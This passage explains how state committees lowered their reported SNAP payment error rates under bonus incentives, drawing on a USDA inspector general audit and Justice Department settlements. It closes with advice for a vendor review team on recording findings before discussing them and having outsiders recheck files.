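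Committees also reviewed errors before states submitted their results. One state's committee reviewed 53 error cases and reduced or removed the errors in 16, which lowered the state's reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. In seven of the states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, objected that the audit hadn't documented other possible reasons for the fall. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. One state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

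USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, which prevented the department from calculating a national error rate for 2015. FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported* gives a national rate of 6.3% for 2017, after repairs to the system, compared with 3.66% in 2014. The department attributed the rise to better measurement, although some of it could have been a real increase in errors.

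By the time of its settlement with Tennessee, the Justice Department had recovered over $67 million from eight state agencies, a consulting firm and the firm's owner. According to USDA OIG (2021), Wisconsin's alleged practices included leaving verifying information out of documents it made available to federal staff. This may help explain why the federal rechecks weren't enough, even though there were about 25,000 a year, half the number of state reviews (USDA, *SNAP Payment Error Rate*, 2018).

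The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to USDA (2026). Brookings calculates that 35 states may have to pay 5% to 15% of benefits themselves in fiscal 2028, depending on their error rates.

A vendor team has no bonus money at stake, only extra work and perhaps some embarrassment, so it should face less pressure. It can still borrow a rule from the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which lets committees discuss individual cases only after the state has submitted its results. Reviewers would record each finding before discussing it. The company should also define a minor error in writing before anyone finds one, and have someone outside the team recheck some of the files marked "correct" or "minor", using the original evidence rather than the reviewer's notes.

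Making the first error less burdensome to report also helps. After one wrong approval, the team could search for related vendors and check that whole group, then move to checking everything if a second, unrelated one turns up within the next 100 checks. If the company lends the team extra reviewers at that point, the person who recorded the error doesn't have to clear the queue alone.
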